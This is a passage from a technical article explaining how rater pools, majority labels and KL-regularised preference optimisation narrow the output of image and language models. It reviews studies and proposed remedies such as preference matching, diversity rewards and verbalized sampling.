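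DICES also has a second set of 990 conversations, rated by people in the United States and India. PRISM and DIVE recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and Community Alignment used a data-labelling platform. So even these broader pools are made up of people who do paid tasks online. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated.

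### Differences between groups and within them

The four datasets show how well a rater's age, gender, ethnicity or country predicts their judgements, and so how much a developer might change the ratings by recruiting different people. None of the datasets measures typicality.

In PRISM, model rankings depended on where participants came from. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this could be chance, because the leading models often changed places when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people. Preferences varied even among people who asked nearly the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

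When participants in the representative American sample saw up to four answers, even the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of receiving the highest score. This could reflect differences between groups and between individuals, but also the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM ratings.

DIVE gives a rougher but more useful estimate of how much demographics matter. The probability that a randomly chosen Black rater gave an image a higher harm score than a randomly chosen White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest.

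If two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probability of 0.57 means that their averages differ by

√2 × Φ⁻¹(0.57) ≈ 0.25 standard deviations,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. For groups of equal size, membership would then account for 0.25² / (0.25² + 4), or about 1.5%, of the variation in scores. The same calculation gives about 0.8% for gender. These are approximations, because raters used a five-point scale, but they suggest that either characteristic alone explains very little.

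Averages can hide disagreement between two groups if one rates some images higher than the other does and some lower. To measure this, Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for women, so women agreed with each other only slightly more than with men. It was higher for some narrower groups, and highest for young Black raters, at about 1.4. Overall agreement in DIVE was 0.24. If young Black raters agreed with outsiders at that level, their agreement with each other would be only about 0.33. Agreement would probably be higher for ordinary images, because the researchers chose images on which earlier raters were split.

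Small average differences between groups can still change whether a panel flags a particular image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, drawn either from one ethnic group or from everyone else. Of the 450 images selected for possible bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 5 to 6%) that the other panel passed. These disagreements could matter more to the people depicted than the small average difference suggests.

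Which group appears to agree most can also depend on how agreement is measured. In DICES-350, Latino raters agreed most by a measure that corrects for chance, but White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Every rater judged every conversation, so the result cannot be due to raters seeing different conversations.

The survey behind Community Alignment found that people's preferences varied widely within each country, but the distribution of preferences was very similar across all five countries studied. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples, everyday requests such as help with a wedding toast. For each request, participants chose among four answers, including three that expressed different values. Some answers emphasized religion and tradition, for instance, while others emphasized reason and social change.

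The method may partly explain that similarity. The researchers wrote the requests and answers in English, had them translated, and dropped a few that made no sense in another country. Houses, clothes and food vary more visibly between countries than advice on a wedding toast, so raters' ideas of a typical house probably differ more by country than these preferences did.

Individual habits may also explain apparent demographic patterns. In 2025, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict people's ratings from their demographic characteristics. Training improved the predictions, mainly because the models learned the habits of particular raters. They learned little about how demographics related to ratings.

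### What a majority label removes

Suppose that 70% of a rater pool considers a pitched-roof house typical, and the other 30% considers a flat-roofed courtyard house typical. Raters compare equally good pictures of the two and always choose the type they find typical. If the whole pool votes on each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the pitched roof wins every time, and the training data are the same as if every rater had preferred it.

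Usually only a few people vote on each pair. The table shows the results when a developer draws those voters at random from this pool, and the score difference a reward model would learn under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Raters per pair | Labels favouring the pitched roof | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 25 | 98% | 4.03 |
| Whole pool | 100% | No upper limit |

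With one rater per pair, the labels preserve the 70/30 split but don't show whether it comes from two groups or from indecisive individuals. Adding raters and taking a majority vote makes the labels more consistent but exaggerates the majority preference. Majority voting is useful when a question has a right answer, such as whether a picture contains three pebbles, and raters disagree because of carelessness. But when they disagree because they live among different houses, it removes accurate information about their preferences.

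Keeping every vote avoids the exaggeration, but measuring a minority's size takes many votes. With ten raters per pair, the estimate of a 30% minority has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for 2,582 of its prompts, which is enough to reveal large splits but not to measure them precisely.

### When a broader pool helps

Recruiting more people who prefer the courtyard house changes the learned preference if the developer keeps individual votes and the pictures include both types. Suppose, more realistically, that raters choose the type they find typical only 60% of the time. If 70% of raters find the pitched roof typical and 30% the courtyard house, the pitched roof wins 54% of votes (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%). In an evenly split pool it wins 50%, and the reward model learns no preference between the two.

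That would remove one pressure towards narrow output, but it would not add courtyard houses that the generator rarely draws. Averaging can also favour a third type that nobody likes best. Suppose each group scores its own type at 2, the other group's at 0 and a plain modern house at 1.5. In an evenly split pool, both traditional types average 1, and the modern house averages 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the modern house would win about 60% of comparisons with either traditional type. A broader pool could then make the output more uniform, because the modern house is the only type both groups like, even if only mildly.

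Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate different groups of participants choosing one model for everyone, and measured how well each choice suited others. In the American sample, a representative group of 100 made better choices for the population than 100 men did. A group of 100 White participants did better still on average across the whole population, but their choices left the non-White minority worse off than the representative group's did.

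A broader pool of raters also achieves little if the answers they choose from are too similar. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew sets of four answers to their everyday requests from a language model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values, so a rater who wanted one usually could not choose it. Asking the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

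The researchers then tested whether training could teach a model to prefer particular values. GPT-4o stood in for raters who always preferred, for example, the more traditional answer. Even with raters this consistent, fine-tuned models beat their original versions only about half the time when the training answers came from ordinary sampling. Drawing the answers from 21 different models did not solve the problem. Training on deliberately varied answers from a single model raised the win rate to around 70 to 90%.

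GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment does not show that people would have noticed the same improvement. But it judged every condition, so the comparison is good evidence that the choice of answers matters. The equivalent for images would be to include courtyard houses in the pairs deliberately, rather than wait for a generator to produce them. Community Alignment applies this principle by asking for varied answers in its first round.

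### Separate labels and separate reward models

Developers could instead train a reward model for each group. In the house example, one would favour pitched roofs and the other courtyard houses, however small the second group was. This preserves a minority preference that a single score would average away, but it works only if the groups capture the main differences in preference. Most of the variation in the Community Alignment survey was within countries, so a separate model for each country would have missed it.

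Asking a language model to imitate a group is cheaper than recruiting its members, but the evidence that this works is weak. Rastogi and colleagues asked Gemma, a small Google model, to rate the DIVE images. The rank correlation between its ratings and people's rose from about 0.02 to 0.23 when the prompt named a demographic group. The increase was similar for every group, so Gemma may have become better at judging harm in general without becoming better at matching each group's views. Adding examples of people's ratings did not consistently improve the results.

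A developer with separate scores still has to decide how to use them. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed inferring the groups from raters' choices, then training a generator to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In their experiments, this raised win rates for minority groups by more than 33% without making results worse for the majority. With the three houses, however, the same rule would always select the plain modern one, which scores 1.5 with both groups, so treating groups more equally does not necessarily produce more variety.

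If the generator gave each user the output that their own group prefers, it would depict both kinds of traditional house again, but each person might still see only one. The developer would also have to guess each user's group and assume that a user from a courtyard-house region wants a courtyard house. To show each user some of both, the developer would have to train the generator towards a mixture, such as 70% pitched roofs and 30% courtyard houses. The developer could get those proportions from the individual votes, but not from a majority label.

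## How training turns a slight preference into narrow output

Even when a developer keeps individual votes, the usual training method often exaggerates whatever preference the reward model has learned, rather than making a generator draw pitched roofs and courtyard houses in the proportions that raters prefer. If raters favour typical outputs, training makes the starting model's most common outputs even more common. Training also amplifies majority preferences that have nothing to do with typicality, so a model's narrow output does not prove that its raters favoured typical examples.

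### Sharpening what is already common

Preference optimization looks for the best compromise between average reward and the KL penalty. At that point, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. This means that r(y) − β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every output y, where r(y) is the output's reward, π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model and π\*(y) is its probability under the tuned model. Rearranging gives

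π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Training therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues worked out what happens when the reward includes a typicality bias of strength α:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y).

Here r_true is the output's true usefulness. They also included a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) is π_ref raised to the power α/β, the tuned model becomes

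π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several outputs are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and also cancels. Training then raises the starting probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. The table applies this to the invented base model, treating each kind of bird as a single output.

| γ | Songbird / eagle / duck / penguin | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
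|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60 / 25 / 10 / 5% | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| 2 (α = β) | 83 / 14 / 2 / 1% | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| 4 (α = 3β) | 97 / 3 / 0.07 / 0.005% | 0.06 | 1.1 |

Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker, which matters most for requests such as jokes or stories, where many answers are about equally good.

The α estimated from HelpSteer must be converted before it goes into this formula, because it is a weight per token and the formula needs one for the whole output. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, γ would be about 1.03, whereas using 0.57 without converting it would give 6.7.

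A γ close to 1 can still have a large effect on long answers, because their total log-probabilities differ so much. Suppose two 200-token answers are equally useful, but one is 0.6 nats per token more predictable. Its reward is higher by 0.57 × 0.6, or 0.34, so at β = 0.1 training would multiply its odds relative to the other answer by about 30.

The formula also applies to individual pictures, and each kind of bird can be drawn in many ways. Suppose the base model divided its 60% of songbirds evenly among 100 different pictures but always drew the same penguin. Squaring the probabilities would then take songbirds from 12 times as common as penguins to 1.4 times. Whether typicality bias removes kinds of bird therefore depends on whether raters respond to the kind of bird or to how standard a particular picture looks.

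The derivation also equates typicality with the starting model's probabilities, which most closely reflect frequency. If raters preferred convertibles because they were closer to an ideal car, but the starting model mostly drew grey hatchbacks, training would instead move the output away from them.

### Amplifying a majority

Training can narrow a model's output even when the model starts with an even mix. Suppose that a model initially draws songbirds and penguins equally often, and that raters choose the songbird 60% of the time, for any reason. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the songbird's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of drawing a songbird by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the tuned model matches the raters' 60/40 split, but at β = 0.1 it draws songbirds about 98% of the time.

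The next table compares this case with the invented base model, which draws 12 songbirds for every penguin before training. Each figure is songbirds' share of the songbirds and penguins drawn after training.

| β | Even start, 60% of choices favour songbirds | 12-to-1 start, 60% favour songbirds | 12-to-1 start, 60% favour penguins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 96% | 84% |
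| 0.1 | 98% | 99.9% | 17% |

At β = 0.1, a slight preference for penguins would be enough to turn a model that mostly drew songbirds into one that mostly drew penguins. A weak penalty can thus let output narrow towards either common or uncommon examples. Typicality bias matters because, for every prompt, it favours whatever the starting model already produced most.

Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which training all but eliminates a minority preference. They attribute it to the KL penalty, so better ratings or a more accurate reward model would not prevent it. The table shows part of the problem, since a model that starts at 12 to 1 does not match the raters' 60/40 split even at β = 1, because training multiplies their preference by that initial imbalance.

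GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* by analysing the distribution that training aims for. When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. When two answers have equal rewards, the usual penalty preserves their starting proportions, so a good answer that was rare stays rare. Reversing the two models in the KL formula does not solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself leads to collapse, whatever algorithm the developer uses.

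These results describe the end point of ideal training. Developers usually stop earlier, and a neural network cannot adjust the probability of every output separately. A real model may therefore keep more variety than the formulas predict, but training can also reduce variety in ways the formulas leave out.

### Less variety in tuned image models

Image generators tuned on reward models lose variety. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. Given the same prompt, the tuned models repeatedly produced similar subjects in similar compositions. The researchers also plotted numerical representations of the images, and the area these covered shrank steadily during training.

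The researchers used GRPO, a method that generates a group of images for each prompt and trains the model towards those that score above the group's average. GRPO divides each image's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify small differences. If songbirds score 20.1 and penguins 20.0, the gap can count as much as if songbirds had scored 25. A reward model that scores typical birds only slightly higher could therefore have a strong influence on training when the images are otherwise equally good.

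The KL penalty can also stop preserving rare outputs, because the method estimates it from the images the model currently produces. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that once the model stops drawing something, training has no signal to bring it back. If penguins fell to one image in a thousand, fewer than 2% of 16-image groups would include a penguin.

How training uses the reward also affects how varied the output remains. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 scores and, separately, on scores from the LAION aesthetics predictor. In both cases, variety fell as scores rose. The table shows results when each method could request only a limited number of aesthetic scores. All five versions included a KL penalty, and SQDF is the researchers' own method. They measured variety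 as the mean pairwise distance between images, and how well images matched their prompts with ImageReward.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Match with prompt | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| SQDF-UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

SEIKO-Bootstrap and the two SQDF versions reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SQDF's images were more than twice as varied. Images can therefore score highly without being as repetitive as some methods make them. SQDF saves earlier images and trains on them again, which can keep rare, high-scoring images in use. In a separate test, training without the saved images raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 but lowered variety from 0.58 to 0.56.

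The other methods' images converged on whatever the aesthetics predictor scored highly, which was sometimes barely recognizable. Their poor match with the prompt also suggests that they did not converge on the most typical example of the requested subject, so training can make images more alike without making them more typical.

### Optimizing an unattractive face

Faces offer a more specific test, because audits had already found that several reward models give attractive faces high scores. Mannering and colleagues tuned one generator on HPSv2.1 and another on PickScore, and produced 5,000 faces after each of three rounds of training. They used a separate model to estimate attractiveness from 0 to 1. Average attractiveness tended to rise with training, and the tuned generators' faces were noticeably younger and more often female.

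The attractiveness scores also varied less after training, partly because many were close to the top of the scale. The changes in age and gender are better evidence that the generators had come to depict a narrower range of people.

In another experiment, the researchers prompted three generators for "a photo of an unattractive face". Over 20 steps, they adjusted the random noise each image started from to raise the image's HPSv2.1 score, this time without retraining the generators. Average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. PixArt-α's HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

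PixArt-α was able to draw an unattractive face, since it did so when asked before optimization. HPSv2.1 scores images partly on how well they match the prompt, so it should have preferred such faces, but it gave higher scores to images that contradicted the request. It may have handled the word "unattractive" badly, perhaps because the word contains "attractive". Even so, the result shows that optimizing a reward can override an explicit description, and it would do so even more easily when the prompt is only "a photo of a face".

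### Training on millions of votes

Developers now have far more votes than the older public datasets contain. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, the company behind the LMArena leaderboards. Visitors cast the votes between April 2025 and June 2026, comparing images from more than 100 generators. The researchers removed careless voters and poor prompts, then trained the model to predict the remaining choices using the Bradley–Terry formula.

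Even with more votes behind it, the reward was not safe to optimize by itself. When the researchers trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on either the Arena reward model or PickScore, the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. They observed that some reward models encouraged unrequested garbled text. Tuned generators also tended to make images too photorealistic, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. As with the unattractive face, a generally popular look replaced the one the prompt described.

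Ban and colleagues therefore combined the preference reward with checklists. A language model turned 10,000 training prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contained what the prompt specified, and wrote another 26,000 about unwanted additions. Other checks covered known faults, such as excessive photorealism. An image with one of these faults lost any positive preference reward.

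The checklist for unwanted additions applies only when a prompt calls for a strict reading. If the prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, the generator can add a woman or some flowers without losing reward. This avoids one pressure towards plain, standard images, but it doesn't reward the generator for drawing different roads.

The tuned FLUX.2-dev scored 69 points higher than the original on Arena's leaderboard, which means it would win about 60% of direct comparisons. These votes are a poor check on variety because each voter compares one image from each model, so a generator could gain points while drawing the same songbird for every user. The photorealism check has the same weakness, since it compares each new image with one from the original generator. A check for lost variety would have to compare whole batches of images.

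### Changing what training aims for

One way to preserve variety is to replace the objective that amplifies preferences. Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which rewards the model for spreading its probability among outputs so that it reproduces the raters' split. In the bird example, a 60/40 preference would lead to 60/40 output from any starting mix. This method could give too much probability to nonsense if applied to every possible string of text, so they also developed a conditional version for language models. Preference matching stops training from exaggerating a typicality bias, but it still reproduces any bias in the ratings.

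*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward inherently favours a single output, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing an output's reward by the model's current probability of producing it, so that frequent outputs receive less reward each time. Without a KL penalty, the model then produces outputs in proportion to their reward, so two pictures with rewards of 3 and 2 would appear in a ratio of 60 to 40. The penalty is therefore no longer needed to prevent collapse.

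GX-Chen and colleagues instead rescale rewards so that training gives substantial probability to all high-scoring outputs. In the bird example, a penguin as good as a songbird would need an extra reward of β log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5β, to become equally common. In the sharpening formula, this is equivalent to setting α to −β, which makes γ zero and removes the starting model's preferences. The method improved variety and performance in both language models and models that generate chemical structures.

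A developer could also flatten the starting proportions only partly. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to keep several successful ways of completing a task. They raised the starting model's probabilities for successful actions to a power between 0 and 1, usually 0.5. A power of 0.5 would change the invented bird mix to about 43, 28, 17 and 12%. Of the training methods they compared, theirs had the highest success rates and the widest range of successful strategies on two game benchmarks and a simulated shopping site.

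Those tasks have a clear test of success, so the researchers could treat two different solutions as equally good. Pictures of birds would first have to be judged good enough. If a reward model with a typicality bias were the judge, it might score pictures of penguins too low to pass, so they would not be among the pictures treated as equally good.

### Rewarding differences

Other methods add an explicit reward for variety. Liu, Li and colleagues rewarded each image for differing from others in its group, added random noise to the prompt's numerical representation, and excluded outlying images from each training step. Excluding outliers could remove the only penguin in its group, but it also prevents a low score from directly reducing that image's probability.

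At the same level of reward, the researchers' method produced images that were 4 to 81% more varied than those from other methods, depending on the comparison. At equal variety, it scored 14 to 56% higher on the training reward.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a way to make variety optional in a language model. During training, the model receives each request under six numbered roles, such as "You are role 3". An answer gets a bonus for differing from the most similar answer given under another role, but only if its quality score exceeds a threshold based on the original model's answers. Further penalties discourage superficial differences, such as switching language or adding unnecessary length.

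After this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 distinct shades of blue in 100 replies, compared with about 18 before. On a wider set of tests, the average distance between its answers was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, the strongest rival training method. Its score on a related version of the Vendi score was 4.4, compared with 2.86 for DivPO. Because the training also rewarded distance between answers, the count of blues is more convincing evidence than the distance alone. The model's average score on general tests of knowledge and reasoning was also about 10 percentage points higher than the original model's.

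Leaving out the role restores the model's ordinary behaviour, which is useful for questions with one correct answer. But a person who asks for a shade of blue may still get the usual one unless the service adds a role to the request. The quality threshold could also favour typical answers, because a reward model that scored unusual answers too low would prevent them from getting the bonus.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve variety from pretraining onward by adding short descriptions of topic and content to the pretraining documents. The model learned to produce a description before the text. Later training changed how it wrote the text but did not directly train it to choose different descriptions. On a story-writing test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between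 an ordinarily tuned model and its base model. The researchers addressed collapse caused by training on sample answers, so the method's effect on preference optimization is less certain.

### Asking for several answers

Users cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can change the request. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They argue that a model that has collapsed onto its most likely answer will repeat the same joke when asked for one, but that its most likely answer to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. A user can also ask only for responses with a probability below 10%, which encourages less common ones.

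In one test, direct requests to name a US state produced California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest. When asked for a distribution instead, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that closely followed how often each state appeared in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Asking for a distribution restores the variety of the training text along with its imbalances, so a state that people seldom write about would still get a low probability.

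In creative writing tests, verbalized sampling made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety, and more capable models benefited more. The tuned models could evidently still produce many outputs that they rarely gave in response to direct requests. These results do not show that typicality bias had suppressed those outputs, because verbalized sampling could also recover variety lost for other reasons.

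*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports an even larger difference for travel destinations. A single request for a distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations, while 300 separate requests for one destination produced only two different ones. Separate replies can repeat each other but the items in a list have to differ, so this comparison cannot show whether asking for probabilities adds anything to asking for a list.

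*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared verbalized sampling with asking for every possible answer, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. The score is the total quality of all distinct answers, divided by the highest possible total for 200 answers. The table shows the results for open-ended questions after 50 answers. The original form of verbalized sampling puts its instructions in the system prompt, which sets general rules for the model, so the researchers tested the instructions both inside and outside the system prompt.

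| Model and position of instructions | List only | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, user's prompt | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Llama 8B, user's prompt | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 8.9% | 9.1% |

Zhang and colleagues had also tested ordinary lists and found that verbalized sampling worked better. They typically asked for a few answers at a time, whereas Liu, Xu and colleagues asked for as many as the model could think of, which may explain the disagreement. A user who wants variety can reasonably start by asking for a long list. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several answers together made tuned models' output more varied, but still less varied than that of their base models.

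Asking for long lists can also lower the quality of the answers. When Liu, Xu and colleagues chose among 18 models at random, asking for one answer at a time produced about 14 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all possible answers raised the number of distinct answers to 28 but lowered average quality to 3.7, and answers further down a list tended to be worse. The quality scores came from a reward model, so some of the decline could reflect a bias against unusual answers.

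## Other causes of narrow output

Preference optimization is only one possible cause of narrow output. A model may also draw the same songbird every time because of the pictures and captions it learned from or the sample answers it imitated. In Olmo 3, a family of language models whose training stages are public, imitating sample answers removed more variety than preference optimization did. Image generators can also lose variety after training, through settings that control image generation, such as guidance, or software that rewrites the user's prompt.

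### Training data and captions

The simplest alternative explanation is that a model depicts whatever was common in its training data. If so, its output should be about as varied as that data, or as comparable work by people.

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) compared stories by language models and people. Six models continued a story in which a talking animal says that it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. The researchers used seven kinds of animal, never stated the animal's gender, and inferred from the pronouns what gender, if any, each story gave it. The people's stories came from an earlier survey that used almost the same opening, but the animal's destination was always the river.

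| Who wrote the stories | Male | Female | Neutral or no pronoun | Males per female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 people | 39.9% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 3 |
| Six models, 23,800 stories | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 19 |

ScienceAlert's *Virtually absent* reports that male animals appeared only twice as often as female ones in 300 popular children's books. Human writing can therefore explain why the models favoured males, but probably not why they favoured them so strongly. The comparison is imperfect because the models learned from far more than children's books and the survey's participants were readers of one online magazine.

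In UW iSchool's *AI nearly erases female animal characters in kids' stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh hypothesizes that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. That can be only part of the explanation, because if the models had made more characters neutral but kept people's three-to-one split among the rest, about 11% of characters would still have been female. Finkley and colleagues suspect that later training is the cause, partly because models from the same developer behaved differently. Their results cannot separate the influence of raters from that of sample answers or written rules.

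In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) compared AI-written stories directly with training data. They collected 20,000 stories from four models using requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and half contained a lighthouse. The researchers then counted these words in contemporary novels and in the fiction used to train Olmo 3, one of the four models. The table gives occurrences per million words.

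| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Later training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Frequency in the data cannot explain these stories. A simple preference for typical stories does not explain them either, since few people write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. The 11 words were more common in the stories used for preference optimization (8.0% contained one) than in those used as sample answers (3.0%). But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each preference pair. If the rejected stories contained the words just as often, the preference labels did not train the model to favour those words.

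Banning particular words does not solve the problem either. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested 20 models and found that, when given a list of names to avoid, the models began repeating other names. The data may determine which name a model repeats, while something else causes the repetition.

The captioning habits that may have biased CLIP could also affect image generators. Suppose a collection has 12 times as many pictures of songbirds as of penguins, and people caption half of the songbird pictures "a bird" but only a tenth of the penguin pictures. Among pictures captioned "a bird", songbirds then outnumber penguins by 60 to 1. A model that reproduced this ratio would hardly ever draw a penguin when asked for "a bird".

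Captions also make it hard to tell whether a model exaggerates the bias in its data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with training images whose captions named the same occupation. The model appeared to amplify gender bias by 12.57% on average, but not all of the difference could be attributed to the model, because the test prompts were less detailed than the training captions. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) also reports more gender bias in generated images than in the training data on average, but less for some occupations, such as designer.

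### Imitating sample answers

Language models learn from sample answers during supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference optimization. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the outputs were after each stage of training in 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters.

The versions came from three lines of development that shared a base model. The Think line was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and was fine-tuned on about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The third line, RL-Zero, used reinforcement learning without fine-tuning or DPO.

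Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from mathematics to fiction. The researchers measured variety as the average distance in meaning between pairs of final answers. The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
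| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Instruct was fine-tuned from a model that had only 38% of the base model's variety. Fine-tuning raised this to 62%, which left Instruct 38 points below the base model. Broader sample answers could explain the increase, though retraining a narrowed model might itself affect variety.

DPO accounts for about a third of Instruct's total loss of variety and very little of Think's. Its effect depends on how much variety is left to remove, so these shares are not fixed. It removed 37% of the variety remaining in Instruct and 11% of that remaining in Think.

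The shares also don't measure the effect of human raters. Olmo 3's developers built many of the preference pairs with Delta Learning, which treats a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's, and added pairs judged by a GPT model for Instruct. Human preferences could still have influenced either stage indirectly. For example, some of Instruct's sample answers came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. If that training had narrowed GPT-4's writing, Olmo 3 would have learned the narrower writing by imitation, and the loss would appear under fine-tuning in the table.

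Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. In fiction, the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Even so, an AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in fiction, but its stories were no better than the base model's.

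The Think model's stories also became more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. The preference for predictable wording that Zhang and colleagues measured should have made the wording more uniform too. The result suggests that the narrowing in Olmo 3's fiction had another cause, or that a base model's word probabilities are a poor guide to which stories disappear.

Fine-tuning does not always make output too narrow. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two answers from the target population match. The resulting ratio, R, is above 1 when the model is too narrow and below 1 when it is too varied. If the invented 60/25/10/5% mix of birds described what people draw, two drawings would show the same kind of bird 43.5% of the time. A model that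 drew songbirds 97% of the time would then have an R of about 2.2, and one that drew all four kinds equally often would have an R of 0.57.

The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on people's survey answers and, separately, on human solutions to programming problems. Before this training, three of the four models gave survey answers that were too narrow, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On the programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied. With enough human examples, the ratios in both tests moved close to 1. In experiments with artificial languages, training on limited data produced output that was too narrow in some cases and too varied in others.

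Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the difference between the two matching probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human and model distributions. A model that imitates its examples closely must therefore be about as varied as they are. That helps if the examples come from many people, but if they come from two similar models, the new model will reproduce their narrowness.

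### Guidance during image generation

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2022, combines the estimates as

(1 + w) × estimate with prompt − w × estimate without prompt.

At w = 0, the model uses only the estimate with the prompt. A larger w exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes, which improves the match between image and prompt but reduces variety, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), guidance is approximately equivalent to sharpening the distribution of images, which suppresses rare kinds. With the formula above, an image's probability becomes roughly proportional to

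p(image) × p(prompt | image)^(1 + w).

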